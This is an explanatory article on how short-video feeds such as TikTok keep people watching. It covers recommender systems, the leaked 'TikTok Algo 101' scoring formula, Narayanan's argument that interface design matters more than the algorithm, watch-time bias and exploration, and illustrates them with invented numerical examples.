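# Why short-video feeds are hard to stop watching: interface design, recommendation algorithms and how they work together

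## How short-video feeds differ from earlier feeds

A short-video feed fills a phone's screen with one brief clip at a time. Each clip starts playing as soon as it appears, and the viewer either lets it run or swipes up to the next one. The feed has infinite scroll, meaning that it has no end and no page breaks. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched in 2016, made the format popular. People spend more than 70% of their time in the app on its main screen, the For You feed, according to *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The ruling also describes how other large platforms adopted short video. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and Google's YouTube has Shorts. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook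 time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Short videos by strangers, selected by software, had mostly taken its place.

TikTok felt different to many newcomers, although its recommendation software was similar to that of rival apps. Amazon was recommending products in the late 1990s, and the big social platforms adopted the technique in the 2010s. In *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm*, Carrigan recalled that a few weeks on the app had convinced him it was "radically different" from Facebook and Twitter, because the stream adapted to him so quickly that it stunned him and follower counts seemed to matter little. He then read a leaked description of how TikTok scores videos and found it "incredibly familiar". Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego whom The New York Times quoted on the same leak, thought that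 most of what he had seen of the system looked "pretty normal".

Comparing kinds of feed is more useful than comparing today's companies, because the companies have copied each other. TikTok told Australian regulators that its own videos, Reels and Shorts were deliberately "indistinguishable in function and user experience". Several kinds of feed now appear in the same app.

### How a recommender system builds a feed

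A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. Personalisation means basing those predictions on the user's own past behaviour rather than on what is popular with everyone. The large platforms build their feeds in roughly the same four steps.

A platform holds millions or billions of videos and has a fraction of a second to respond, so its software cannot examine each one closely and must first gather candidates. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes how Google's engineers used a fast, rough model to narrow the whole collection and a slower, more careful model to rank what is left. The first model cuts millions of videos to a few hundred, according to The Morning Paper's summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016). It turns a user's watch history,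 searches and location into a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. Every video has a position on the same map, and the candidates are the videos nearest to the user.

Next, the software predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. In an undated introduction to its system, TikTok says it estimates, among other things, how likely the user is to like, share, finish or skip a video, or to watch it for a certain length of time. The predictions depend on other people's behaviour as much as on the user's. If someone who engaged with two of the same videos as you then engages with a third, the model raises its estimate that you will engage with the third. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Narayanan (2023) describes predicting from how similar users responded to similar posts as the logic common to nearly all the major platforms.

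In the third step, the software combines the predictions into a single score for each video, and in the fourth it ranks the videos from highest score to lowest. TikTok then replaces videos that too closely resemble their neighbours, for instance because they use the same sound, and applies further rules, such as one that keeps videos by account holders under 16 out of the feed.

Recommendation algorithms use two kinds of evidence about the user. Explicit signals are deliberate acts, such as liking a video, following an account or pressing "Not interested". Implicit signals are those people give unintentionally, and the most important is how long they watched. Implicit signals are far more plentiful, which YouTube's engineers gave as their reason for training on watches rather than on thumbs up and down.

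Skipping videos and pressing "Not interested" both change what TikTok shows. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with automated accounts in the mobile app, each given an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos on the For You feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the others within two seconds. The team then copied each account's history onto fresh accounts, so that accounts with the same past could behave differently. Some copies skipped every video, while others pressed "Not interested" on topic videos after watching them. Both groups then saw less of the topic. The button usually had the stronger effect, though users have to long-press or open the share menu to find it. When some of the copies went back to watching topic videos, the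 topic came to dominate many of their feeds again. Accounts with a single interest are much simpler than people, so the size of these effects may not carry over to real users. But because the copies started with the same history, it is fairly safe to say that the signals caused the changes.

A system that used this evidence only to repeat past successes would soon stop learning. Engineers use "exploitation" to mean showing videos the system already expects the user to like, and "exploration" to mean showing videos to learn what the user likes, at the risk that the user won't like them. TikTok (2023) says it intentionally includes an occasional video that matches none of a user's known interests, partly because this helps the company learn what is popular with wider audiences.

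### TikTok's scoring formula

The third step, the score, is the part of TikTok's system that outsiders know best. In December 2021 The New York Times reported on an internal ByteDance document, "TikTok Algo 101", which engineers in Beijing had written for colleagues without technical training. An employee had leaked it, and TikTok confirmed that it was genuine. Gizmodo, in its account of the Times report, printed the formula:

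Score = Plike × Vlike + Pcomment × Vcomment + Eplaytime × Vplaytime + Pplay × Vplay

The Times did not define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the natural interpretation. Each P is the predicted probability that this user will like the video, comment on it or play it. E is the estimated playing time, and each V is the value the company places on the corresponding action. On this reading, the total estimates how much showing this video to this user is worth to TikTok.

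In this example, the choice is between a 15-second clip of a dog and a 60-second recipe video. All the numbers below are invented, including the values of 10 for a like, 20 for a comment, 1 for each second of playing time and 2 for a play. A "play" here means the user lets the video run past its first moments, since every video in a full-screen feed starts by itself.

| | Value (V) | Dog: prediction | Dog: points | Recipe: prediction | Recipe: points |
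|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Comment | 20 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Playing time | 1 per second | 12 seconds | 12.0 | 9 seconds | 9.0 |
| Play | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Score | | | 14.3 | | 11.6 |

The dog video plays first, even though the user is more than twice as likely to like the recipe video. If the value of a like rises from 10 to 100 and everything else, including the predictions, stays the same, the dog video scores 17.9 and the recipe video scores 20.6, so the recipe plays first. A machine-learning model makes the predictions, but people at the company decide the value of each action.

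Facebook's experience shows how much those values can matter. Its 2018 formula for "meaningful social interactions" was also a weighted sum of predicted responses, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. According to Narayanan's reconstruction from leaked documents, a reshare at first counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 Facebook found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and the next year it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5.

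The published TikTok formula contains no values, so it doesn't show how ByteDance weighed a second of viewing against a like. The engineers also called it "highly simplified" and wrote that the real equation followed the same logic with much more detail. According to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, the engineers' document suggests that TikTok might lower the score of videos in a category the user has already watched that day, to avoid boredom, and it describes a penalty for videos that beg for likes. The stated goal was more daily active users, which the engineers pursued through retention (whether people come back) and time spent.

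### Four kinds of feed

The feeds' software is very similar, so the differences between them must lie in what the user does and what the platform can learn from it.

| Feed | Who makes the final choice | What the system can record | What a bad recommendation costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | The user, by following people and stopping at posts | Follows, likes and replies, none of which change the order | A little scrolling, or an unfollow |
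| Facebook's ranked feed of friends' posts | The user, among posts that software has put in order | Likes, comments, reshares, and whose posts the user responds to | A little scrolling, and perhaps a good post missed lower down |
| YouTube's menu | The user, from a shortlist | Videos picked and passed over, and time watched | A click, some wasted viewing, then a return to the menu to choose again |
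| Full-screen feed | The software; the user stays or swipes | Time spent on every video shown, plus likes, shares and follows | One swipe |

Real platforms mix these pure types. Early Facebook and Twitter came close to the first. A user's feed showed posts from the people they followed and, later, posts those people reshared. But such a feed can hold more posts than a user will see. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so what they saw depended on which posts happened to be at the top.

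Around 2010 Facebook ranked posts with a formula called EdgeRank, which weighed how close the user seemed to be to the poster, the type of post, and its age. Engineers set the weights by hand, based on assumptions such as that photos hold people's attention better than text. Machine learning replaced the formula within a few years, but the supply of posts stayed much the same. Ranking could reorder friends' posts but could do little about friends who posted rarely or had become dull. The judge in the Meta case cited stale friend lists as one reason both of Meta's apps turned to strangers' videos.

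YouTube's home page is a menu feed, which shows several items at once and lets the user pick one. Until 2012 the company ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, which rewarded misleading thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time. Suppose YouTube shows one video's thumbnail 1,000 times, and 50 people click and watch for 200 seconds on average. That is 10,000 seconds of viewing, or 10 seconds per showing. A second video, also shown 1,000 times, has a more lurid thumbnail and gets 100 clicks, but its viewers leave after 60 seconds, which is 6 seconds per showing. The second video would rank higher by clicks but lower by expected watch time.

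The 2016 system estimated watch time per showing by training a model to tell clicked showings from unclicked ones, weighting each clicked showing by the seconds watched. For the first video, the model would learn odds of 10,000 to 950, or about 10.5, which is close to the true figure of 10 seconds per showing. The approximation holds as long as people click on only a small share of what they see.

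A menu of thumbnails gives incomplete evidence of what viewers like. YouTube says it learns from the videos viewers ignore as well as those they watch or dismiss. But an ignored thumbnail is hard to interpret, because the viewer may have disliked it, preferred the one beside it, or never looked that far down the page. People pay more attention to videos near the top, and engineers have to correct for that. A click is also an imperfect signal, because it partly reflects the appeal of the thumbnail and title rather than the video.

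A full-screen feed plays one video at a time, with no thumbnail and nothing alongside it, so the number of seconds a user watches is a response to that video alone. Watch time is still ambiguous, since someone may swipe away a clip they would have enjoyed in another mood, or leave one running while they make tea. But the system gets a watch time for every video it shows, without the user choosing to give feedback, and the data accumulate quickly. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

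Full-screen feeds also remove the need to choose each video from a menu. A swipe brings up the next one, so the user has to decide to stop rather than to continue. It is hard to tell from the design alone whether this matters more than the richer data, because the same swipe both brings up the next video and provides the data.

### Engagement and compulsive use

Platforms tune all these systems to engagement, meaning measured use such as minutes watched, sessions per day and likes. Narayanan defines engagement as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. Companies find such scores convenient because they get immediate feedback on every item they show, whereas they can't easily trace a user's satisfaction a year later to one video.

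Measures of engagement can disagree. Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, collected the viewing histories of 347 TikTok users, covering 9.2 million video views. Average daily time on the app doubled after 80 days, which suggests TikTok was getting better at holding these people, but the share of videos they watched to the end stayed at around 45%. The study had no comparison group, so the extra time could equally reflect habit, or people who lost interest leaving the app. Short-term and long-term effects on engagement can also differ. Facebook once found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short run but lowered it over a year.

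Engagement is also an imperfect measure of enjoyment. Someone may watch an angry video to the end and regret it a minute later, but the system will record only that they watched it. YouTube has tried to narrow this gap with surveys. Search Engine Journal quoted Todd Beaupré, a YouTube executive, describing an effort to learn how viewers "feel about the time they're spending", as well as what they do.

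Compulsive use continues against the user's own intentions and is hard to control. Two people who each watch for 90 minutes in an evening could have identical viewing records, even if only one is watching compulsively. One had planned to watch that long and enjoys it. The other opened the app to answer a message, has tried several times this month to cut down, and went to bed an hour later than intended. Use can also be compulsive at only 20 minutes a day, for example if someone watches while driving, or at work after resolving not to.

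An experiment may show that a change to a feed adds ten minutes a day, but that extra time might reflect pleasure, habit or lost control. When people report in surveys that they cannot stop, this is evidence of compulsion, though its strength depends on the questions asked, and it does not identify the feature responsible. Common Sense Media's *Recommended Content in TikTok*, like much public discussion, combines claims about time and control. It warns that an endless feed with autoplay, which starts the next video without any action by the user, can keep people watching for longer than they realise and make breaks harder to take. That may well be right, but each claim needs its own evidence.

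People explain the hold of these feeds in two competing ways. The first explanation is the algorithm, which many people picture as "some magical block of code", as Wei observes in *Seeing Like an Algorithm*. A more careful version is that the algorithm is strong because more data lets it make better predictions. The second explanation, which Narayanan set out in a 2022 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is that TikTok's recommender is standard, and the app is distinctive because it combines that recommender with a full-screen swiping interface and a particular supply of creators.

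## The case that design, not the algorithm, explains TikTok

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, published "TikTok's Secret Sauce" in December 2022, while he was a visiting researcher at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. He accepted that many people find the app uncannily good at guessing what they want. But he rejected the idea that TikTok's algorithm is more advanced than its peers, and wrote that the reason it feels different "has nothing to do with the algorithm itself". The belief he disputed is still common. Axios' *Clean your feed* (2026), a short guide to taming the app, warns readers that if they don't actively steer TikTok's algorithm, "it will steer you".

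There is decent evidence that TikTok's recommendation algorithm is ordinary. The claim that design explains the difference rests mostly on reasoning, and a reader can accept the first claim without the second.

### Why Narayanan calls the recommender standard

TikTok says it bases recommendations on what a user does (likes, shares, follows, comments), what a video contains (captions, sounds, hashtags) and, with less weight, device settings such as language. New users pick categories like pets or travel, or else begin with generally popular videos, and the system adjusts from there. An engineer at YouTube would find all of this familiar. But a company has good reasons to describe its system blandly, so this description alone is weak evidence that the system is ordinary.

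The leaked "TikTok Algo 101" document is better evidence, because ByteDance's engineers wrote it for colleagues. McAuley, the San Diego computer scientist, called its account of the recommender "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff", in a passage that FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) reproduces. He also complained that it gave little detail about how TikTok makes its predictions, which is a large gap. The leaked formula shows how the company adds up predicted likes and predicted seconds of viewing, but not how good the predictions are, so a rival could copy it exactly and still recommend worse videos. Narayanan himself, explaining Facebook's similar formula in 2023, wrote that the system's sophistication lies in calculating the probabilities that go into the formula.

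Narayanan also thinks it implausible that TikTok made a breakthrough nobody else knows about. Recommender systems are a busy research field, and companies keep up by letting their engineers share work at conferences such as RecSys. He argues that a company that cut itself off from this exchange would fall behind. This makes a secret invention unlikely, but one company could still apply well-known methods better than another.

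Code that Twitter published a few months later supported his picture of the industry. Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, found a standard engagement prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use. For TikTok there is only hearsay. The journalist Karen Hao said in a tweet, preserved on the link-sharing site upcarta, that the essay was in line with what she had heard from "company engineers".

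Outsiders disagree about whether TikTok's algorithm uses likes. TikTok lists them among its signals, and the leaked formula has a term for them. But *How to Train Your TikTok*, a companion post by Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation for the claim that the algorithm ignores the heart button. Because outsiders' knowledge is so incomplete, "standard" can only mean that TikTok's system belongs to the same family as its rivals'. That was probably true in 2022, though companies have changed their models since. Nobody outside the company had shown that TikTok's predictions and its rivals' were equally accurate.

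### The cost of a bad recommendation

Narayanan thinks TikTok would feel better than YouTube even if their predictions were equally accurate, because every recommender is wrong most of the time and TikTok's mistakes are easier to skip. In his view, people swipe past a bad recommendation so quickly that they don't consciously notice it, whereas a YouTube viewer has to go back to the menu.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. One video in five is good and gives the viewer 30 seconds of enjoyment. Each of the other four wastes 2 seconds on a full-screen feed but 15 seconds on a menu feed, where the viewer has to start the video, give up on it and find another. Five videos take 30 + 4 × 2 = 38 seconds on the full-screen feed and 30 + 4 × 15 = 90 seconds on the menu feed. The viewer enjoys 79% of that time on the full-screen feed and 33% on the menu feed.

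To match the swipe, the menu could waste only 8 seconds for each good video, about half the time lost on one bad video. It would need a hit rate of about 65% rather than 20%. In general, if *h* is the hit rate, *g* the seconds of enjoyment from a good video and *c* the seconds lost on a bad one, the share of time enjoyed is *hg* / (*hg* + (1 − *h*)*c*). The table changes one assumption at a time.

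| Invented case | Share of time enjoyed, full-screen feed | Share of time enjoyed, menu feed |
|---|---|---|
| One video in five is good, 30 seconds each | 79% | 33% |
| Two in five are good | 91% | 57% |
| One in twenty is good | 44% | 10% |
| One in five is good, 10 minutes each | 99% | 91% |

With these numbers, changing the interface helps the viewer more than doubling the accuracy of a menu's recommendations. Doubling accuracy on the full-screen feed adds only 12 percentage points, because viewers were already wasting little time there.

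The example understates the benefit of menus, because viewers who choose from thumbnails should pick videos that are better than the recommender's average. They would have to filter very well to get from one in five to two in three, which is hard to do from the thumbnail of a 30-second joke and easier when they are looking for a particular lecture. But the example also favors menus by ignoring the time viewers spend choosing the videos that turn out well.

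The share of recommended videos that users enjoy is also unclear. As evidence that most recommendations fail to please, Narayanan cites the fact that TikTok users give hearts to roughly 5% of the videos they view. But people enjoy plenty of videos without tapping anything, and the TikTok users in a study by Zannettou and colleagues watched about 45% of their videos to the end. Narayanan's argument works at either figure, but the size of the effect differs greatly between them.

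In his 2023 essay, Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. He took both numbers as signs that people are hard to predict. But a rate more than five times as high is also what one would expect if TikTok's recommendations were better. It might equally mean that people like a video more readily when it fills the screen, or that platforms count views differently, since a Facebook post can appear on a screen without anyone really looking at it. The figures are therefore consistent both with his view that design explains TikTok and with the view he rejects, that the algorithm does.

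### Why vertical, short and swipeable go together

Narayanan's second design argument is that TikTok's features depend on one another. Swiping is easier when the phone is upright in one hand. Upright video suits short clips of everyday moments, whereas widescreen suits more cinematic material. Short clips in turn practically require swiping, because few people want to search a menu for a 15-second video.

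In the last row of the table, where a good video lasts ten minutes, a few 15-second mistakes hardly matter, and the menu does nearly as well as the swipe. Swiping has a large advantage only when videos are short, so an app that added it to a library of long videos would gain little.

TikTok had all three features from the beginning. YouTube added Shorts to a service built around widescreen video, and Narayanan noticed that many early Shorts looked like ordinary YouTube videos cropped to fit. He thought this was one reason the copies did not work as well, along with the different expectations of the rivals' established creators and audiences. That was a reasonable view in 2022, but he gave no figures comparing cropped videos with videos made for the format. The argument also weakens as the copies improve. If Reels and Shorts are now indistinguishable from TikTok in function, as TikTok told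 Australian regulators, the layout can't explain any remaining differences.

Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *Accountability Infrastructure*, agree that TikTok's algorithm is no more sophisticated than Facebook's or Twitter's, and point instead to its "tight coupling" with the interface. They add that clips of 15 to 60 seconds match the span of short-term memory, which they put at around 15 to 30 seconds, and that this makes the user a passive viewer. They report no experiment testing this, and the match looks loose even on their own numbers. TikTok had also dropped its length limit by then, as Narayanan had noted three months earlier.

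Videos under 15 seconds still dominated the app. Narayanan suggested that this might be because people are more likely to finish a very short video, and the algorithm treats finishing as a strong sign of interest. It would then promote short videos, and creators would make more of them. If he is right, the algorithm helps keep TikTok's videos short, and his argument for the importance of design depends partly on that shortness. He also wrote that the finishing signal probably gives the platform some of its uniqueness, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the algorithm has nothing to do with what sets TikTok apart.

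### Videos people watch but would not pick

Narayanan also sees a drawback to the full-screen feed, which removes the choice that a menu requires. Videos that appeal to what he calls our basest impulses do relatively well there, because people will watch them if they appear but would not click on them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people are offered a clip of a street fight and a clip about repairing a bicycle brake. On a menu, 3 people click on the fight and 6 on the repair. On a full-screen feed, where both clips start by themselves, 60 people watch the fight to the end and 20 finish the repair. The people's tastes haven't changed, but the two designs have produced opposite records of what they prefer. The same algorithm would recommend more repairs if trained on the menu's record and more fights if trained on the feed's.

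In 2023 Narayanan explained this using psychology's distinction between fast, automatic "System 1" thinking and slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking. Implicit signals such as watch time mostly record System 1. His example is a user who swipes past a doctor's reminder to get a flu shot because the doctor doesn't look like the user's idea of a medical expert. The system records a lack of interest, although the user didn't consciously weigh the advice. Narayanan also wrote that platforms deliberately rely on automatic decisions, and that engineers call this "frictionless design". Friction here means any small amount of time or attention needed to get to the next item.

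People sometimes click on impulse too, so menus of videos can also reward it. Narayanan recounts that when YouTube still ranked videos by clicks, sexualised thumbnails spread across the site. He does not measure how much worse a full-screen feed is, which would require comparing how the same people respond to the same videos in both formats.

### Whether a standard algorithm can still matter

Narayanan set out to explain why TikTok felt different from its rivals. If all the big apps have similar recommenders, the recommender can't be why TikTok stands out, but it could still be a large part of why people spend so long on all of them. The essay therefore doesn't show that algorithms have little effect on how long people watch.

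Commenting on the leaked document, McAuley accepted the premise without drawing that conclusion. He too denied that there was any "algorithmic magic", but he attributed TikTok's edge to machine learning combined with enormous amounts of data, highly engaged users and a setting in which people are happy to let software choose for them. Wei had made the related point that much of the recent progress in machine learning came from training similar algorithms on far more data.

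ShareChat, a large Indian social media app, has tested the effects of both interface design and the recommendation algorithm. *Crafting Tomorrow* (Saket, Agarwal and Mehrotra, 2024) reports the interface test, in which the company kept the algorithm the same and showed new videos in a home feed with up to two videos on screen, a grid of thumbnails, and a full-screen feed with autoplay. The full-screen feed got the most engagement and the home feed the least, as Narayanan would predict. However, the researchers note that people who have reached the full-screen feed may already be in the mood to watch videos, which alone could raise engagement.

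The company then kept the interface the same and changed the algorithm. New videos have no viewing history, so the system has to estimate where each one belongs on its map of tastes. One method placed a new video at the average position of popular videos in its genre. A more complex method, called MEMER, used the video's images, text and sound.

| ShareChat's new videos | Genre average | MEMER |
|---|---|---|
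| Engagement per view | 0.99% | 1.45% |
| Videos watched almost to the end | 26.3% | 28.7% |

Engagement per view rose by nearly half, and the share of videos people finished rose by about a tenth. Both methods are standard in Narayanan's sense, since ShareChat's engineers publish their work, but choosing between them still made a visible difference. The test covered only new videos, where accurate predictions matter most, so the gain across a whole feed was probably smaller.

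*WatchLens* (2026) supports the same conclusion with even simpler algorithms. Participants used an interface modelled on TikTok, with the same 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. One group's list of next videos came from the category they were already watching, while the other group's was an even mix of all five. The results were consistent with this difference affecting both how long people watched a video and whether they went on to another. But the researchers had replaced the swipe with a click on a recommended video, so the study can't show whether the recommendation rule would matter as much on a feed where people can continue without choosing the next video.

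Narayanan's later writing gives algorithms more weight than the 2022 essay does. In 2023 he described many of social media's effects as products of people and algorithms interacting, and criticised explanations that blame only one of them. He argued that recommenders are imprecise about individuals but powerful in aggregate, because they are good at finding videos with wide appeal and at matching niche videos to the few people who want them. He also expected their role to grow. The Berkman Klein Center's *Arvind Narayanan* page lists a 2025 report, *Better Feeds: Algorithms That Put People First*, whose title suggests that he considers the choice of algorithm important.

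### Feeling accurate and being hard to stop

Most of Narayanan's 2022 essay is about why TikTok seems to know its users so well, which is a different question from why people can't put the app down. Being able to skip bad recommendations easily explains why an hour on TikTok is pleasant, but it doesn't by itself explain why viewers keep watching for a second hour when they had intended to sleep.

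Other writers cross this gap without much comment. Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm* calls the feed "addictively scrollable" and seemingly targeted at the viewer in the same sentence. Lubin and Gilbert argue that the For You algorithm is so magnetic and addictive because it fits the interface closely, but they present no evidence that distinguishes addictive use from heavy use.

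Narayanan comes closest to the subject in the companion post, where he says that it is especially easy to fall into a trap on TikTok because the app relies heavily on its algorithm rather than on videos from accounts the user follows. This is surprising given his essay, but the two can be reconciled, since an ordinary algorithm can still do harm when the app lets it make nearly all the decisions and feeds it mostly unconscious reactions.

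His remedy also works through the algorithm. He advises people to search for subjects they care about, follow an account or two on each, and press "Not interested" after watching something trashy, which in his experience works better than swiping past it. Kaplan and colleagues usually found the same thing with their automated accounts. But a user who follows this advice perfectly gets a feed of better videos, which might be harder to leave.

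The design could lead to compulsive use in a more direct way, which Narayanan does not spell out. In the invented example, a person using the menu returns to it after every video, five times in 90 seconds, and each time they might decide to do something else. A person on the full-screen feed never reaches a page where they must choose what to watch next. If those pauses are what let people stop, removing them would lengthen sessions even if the recommendations were poor. If people mostly leave when they get bored, accuracy would matter more. How accurate a feed feels doesn't show which explanation is right, so testing them requires an experiment that restores the pauses without changing the recommendations.

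## How the interface and the algorithm strengthen each other

Narayanan and the people he was answering treated the interface and the algorithm as rival explanations. In a stronger version of the argument for design, the two depend on each other. A full-screen feed gives the recommender better data and lets it learn from bad recommendations with little inconvenience to the viewer, while better recommendations give people more reason to keep swiping. Because each increases the other's effect, their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. If this coupling describes TikTok well, nobody can credit the interface or the algorithm alone.

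### What one video at a time reveals

Eugene Wei, who writes about the technology industry, accepted in 2020 that TikTok's recommender was standard, but argued that the app's design gave it unusually informative data. On a full-screen feed, he pointed out, watch time and everything else the user does are responses to a single video. Swiping away early counts against the video, while letting it loop, sharing it, or tapping through to other videos with the same sound counts in its favour. Wei calls this "algorithm-friendly design".

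Wei contrasts it with the scrolling feeds of Facebook and Twitter, which put several posts on the screen at once. When a user flicks past half a dozen posts, the company can't tell which one held their attention. Even when someone opens a post, the company may not learn what they thought of it. Wei's example is a person who reads a Facebook post, strongly disagrees, and keeps quiet because the author is a coworker. These networks had a like button but no dislike button, so they collected little evidence of boredom. Wei thinks mildly boring posts do the most damage, because the company sees a user gradually losing interest without knowing which posts are responsible.

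A full-screen feed mainly gives the algorithm a lot of evidence about what people don't want. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a large Chinese short-video platform whose average user gets about 400 videos a day and watches 120 of them for five seconds or more. The other 280 or so are quick rejections, each tied to a particular video.

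Wei's argument also implies that these feeds add some friction as well as removing it. Swiping is easier than going back to a menu but slower than scrolling, because each swipe advances only one item. Wei thinks the extra friction is worth it if the data lead to better recommendations later.

Wei's reasoning is persuasive, but he wrote as an outsider and had no figures on how much the cleaner data improve accuracy. He probably also overstates the contrast with scrolling feeds, where an app can still record how long a post stays on the screen, although it can't reliably divide that time between two posts that are visible together.

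### Why seconds watched can mislead

Watch time is a biased signal even when only one video is on the screen, because longer videos can get more of it. If someone watches all of a 10-second joke but gives up on a two-minute travel video after 20 seconds, the travel video still gets twice as much watch time.

A system that ranks videos by expected seconds will therefore tend to favour long ones. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, showed this happening at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, where the feed shifted progressively towards longer videos over 11 months as the company tried to raise watch time. Ranking by the share of each video watched would instead favour short clips, because they are easier to finish.

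One way to correct the bias is to compare videos only with others of similar length. In the example, watching the joke for 10 seconds might beat 70% of showings of 10-second clips, while watching the longer video for 20 seconds might beat only 30% of showings of two-minute videos, so the joke now scores higher. Zhan and colleagues sorted Kuaishou's videos into groups by length and found that using more groups improved their predictions up to a point. Beyond that, each group contained too little data and the predictions got worse. In live tests on the app, the corrected system predicted watch time more accurately than the existing methods.

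A short video can also hide how interested a viewer is, because it may end before they would have stopped watching. Two people may both watch a 10-second clip to the end, though one was about to leave and the other would have watched for a minute. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, estimated how long each user would have watched if the video had not run out, and converted that estimate into a measure of interest. They ran an A/B test on a platform with tens of millions of daily users, giving the old and new models 5% of traffic each. The new model raised average watch time, even though the company had already optimised the old one heavily.

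Engineers are still working on the problem. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) and *DADF* (2026) both propose further corrections. These corrections matter to the argument about design because two companies with identical screens could collect the same data and differ in how well they interpret it. But even corrected watch time doesn't measure enjoyment. The 2024 team judged its model by whether people watched longer, which was the platform's main goal for short video.

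### Cheap swipes and exploration

The second way the interface can help the algorithm is by reducing the time wasted on exploration. In the invented example from the previous section, a bad recommendation wasted 2 seconds on a full-screen feed and 15 on a menu feed. If a platform tries ten unfamiliar topics on someone and all ten fail, it wastes 20 seconds of that person's time on the full-screen feed and two and a half minutes on the menu feed. The platform can therefore guess more often on the full-screen feed, and it still learns something from each wrong guess.

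TikTok seems to guess often at what users will like. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) examined the first 1,000 videos in the viewing histories of 220 users, all those in the data collected by Zannettou's team who had at least that many. They labelled a video as exploiting a known interest if it had a visible link to the user's past, such as a hashtag shared with something the user had recently liked or watched to the end, or a creator who had appeared in the last 50 videos.

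By this test, TikTok was exploiting known interests in a little over half of the videos. But some links arise by chance, so the researchers shuffled videos between users and repeated the test, which labelled about 20% of the shuffled videos as personalised. Allowing for that noise, they concluded that TikTok exploited users' interests in 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos, which would make the rest exploration.

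That estimate is probably too high. The researchers counted as exploration everything their test could not link to the user's past, and hashtags are a crude guide to what a video is about. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two videos tagged #reddye, one about hair and the other about food colouring. Two videos on the same subject may also have no hashtag in common, and TikTok's software could connect them when the test did not. The 2024 study also did not compare TikTok with a menu feed, so it can't show that easy swiping causes the exploration.

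The figure may also be out of date. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier studies, including this one, with great difficulty. The link to the 2024 study's code did not work, and TikTok had changed its web pages, added more advertisements and livestreams, and begun banning automated accounts more actively. When the team ran its own version in early 2025, two accounts that behaved identically got feeds whose hashtags overlapped by only about 10%, compared with 35% in an audit published in 2022. The researchers took this as a sign of more varied recommendations and possibly more exploration.

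The 2025 study also differed from the 2024 study on which signals matter. The 2024 study had pointed to likes and follows, but the 2025 accounts' feeds responded most strongly to watching. A technical fault may explain part of this difference. When the 2025 team asked TikTok for its data on their accounts, the viewing histories were nearly complete, but most of the likes and follows made through the website were missing. The choice of measure could also change the results completely. Findings about TikTok's algorithm should therefore be reported with their date and method, and the 30% to 50% range is best read as a rough estimate for the early 2020s.

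Exploration may not bother viewers much. Masood and colleagues had 68 people browse their own TikTok feeds in a web browser and rate the experience. They found that people liked changes of topic. Each person also had a session in which the researchers secretly hid a small, random share of the recommended videos, and the experience quickly got worse. The interface was the same in both sessions, so this suggests that the order TikTok chooses matters as well as the videos themselves.

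### Separating the two effects

Defining coupling precisely requires comparing four cases: a weak and a strong algorithm, each on a menu feed and a full-screen feed. The numbers here are invented.

| Minutes of use per day | Menu feed | Full-screen feed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak algorithm | 20 | 30 |
| Strong algorithm | 26 | 50 |

The better algorithm adds 6 minutes on the menu feed and 20 on the full-screen feed. The difference between those two gains is the interaction:

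Interaction = (strong, full-screen − weak, full-screen) − (strong, menu − weak, menu)

= (50 − 30) − (26 − 20) = 14 minutes

The algorithm alone would add 6 minutes and the interface alone would add 10, but together they add 30. The other 14 minutes appear only when a company has both. The algorithm therefore adds 6 minutes to the menu feed but 20 to the full-screen feed. Both figures are correct, so people who start from different feeds can keep disagreeing about how much the algorithm contributes.

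If the bottom-right figure were 36, the interaction would be zero and it would make sense to credit each part separately. Below 36, the interaction would be negative, meaning that one part partly replaces the other. Narayanan's point that swiping hides bad recommendations suggests a negative interaction. In the previous section's example, doubling the share of good videos raised the proportion of time enjoyed by 24 percentage points on the menu feed but by only 12 on the full-screen feed, because bad videos are easier to skip there. If the two parts do strengthen each other, it must be for some additional reason, such as better data or people staying longer when the next video is likely to be good.

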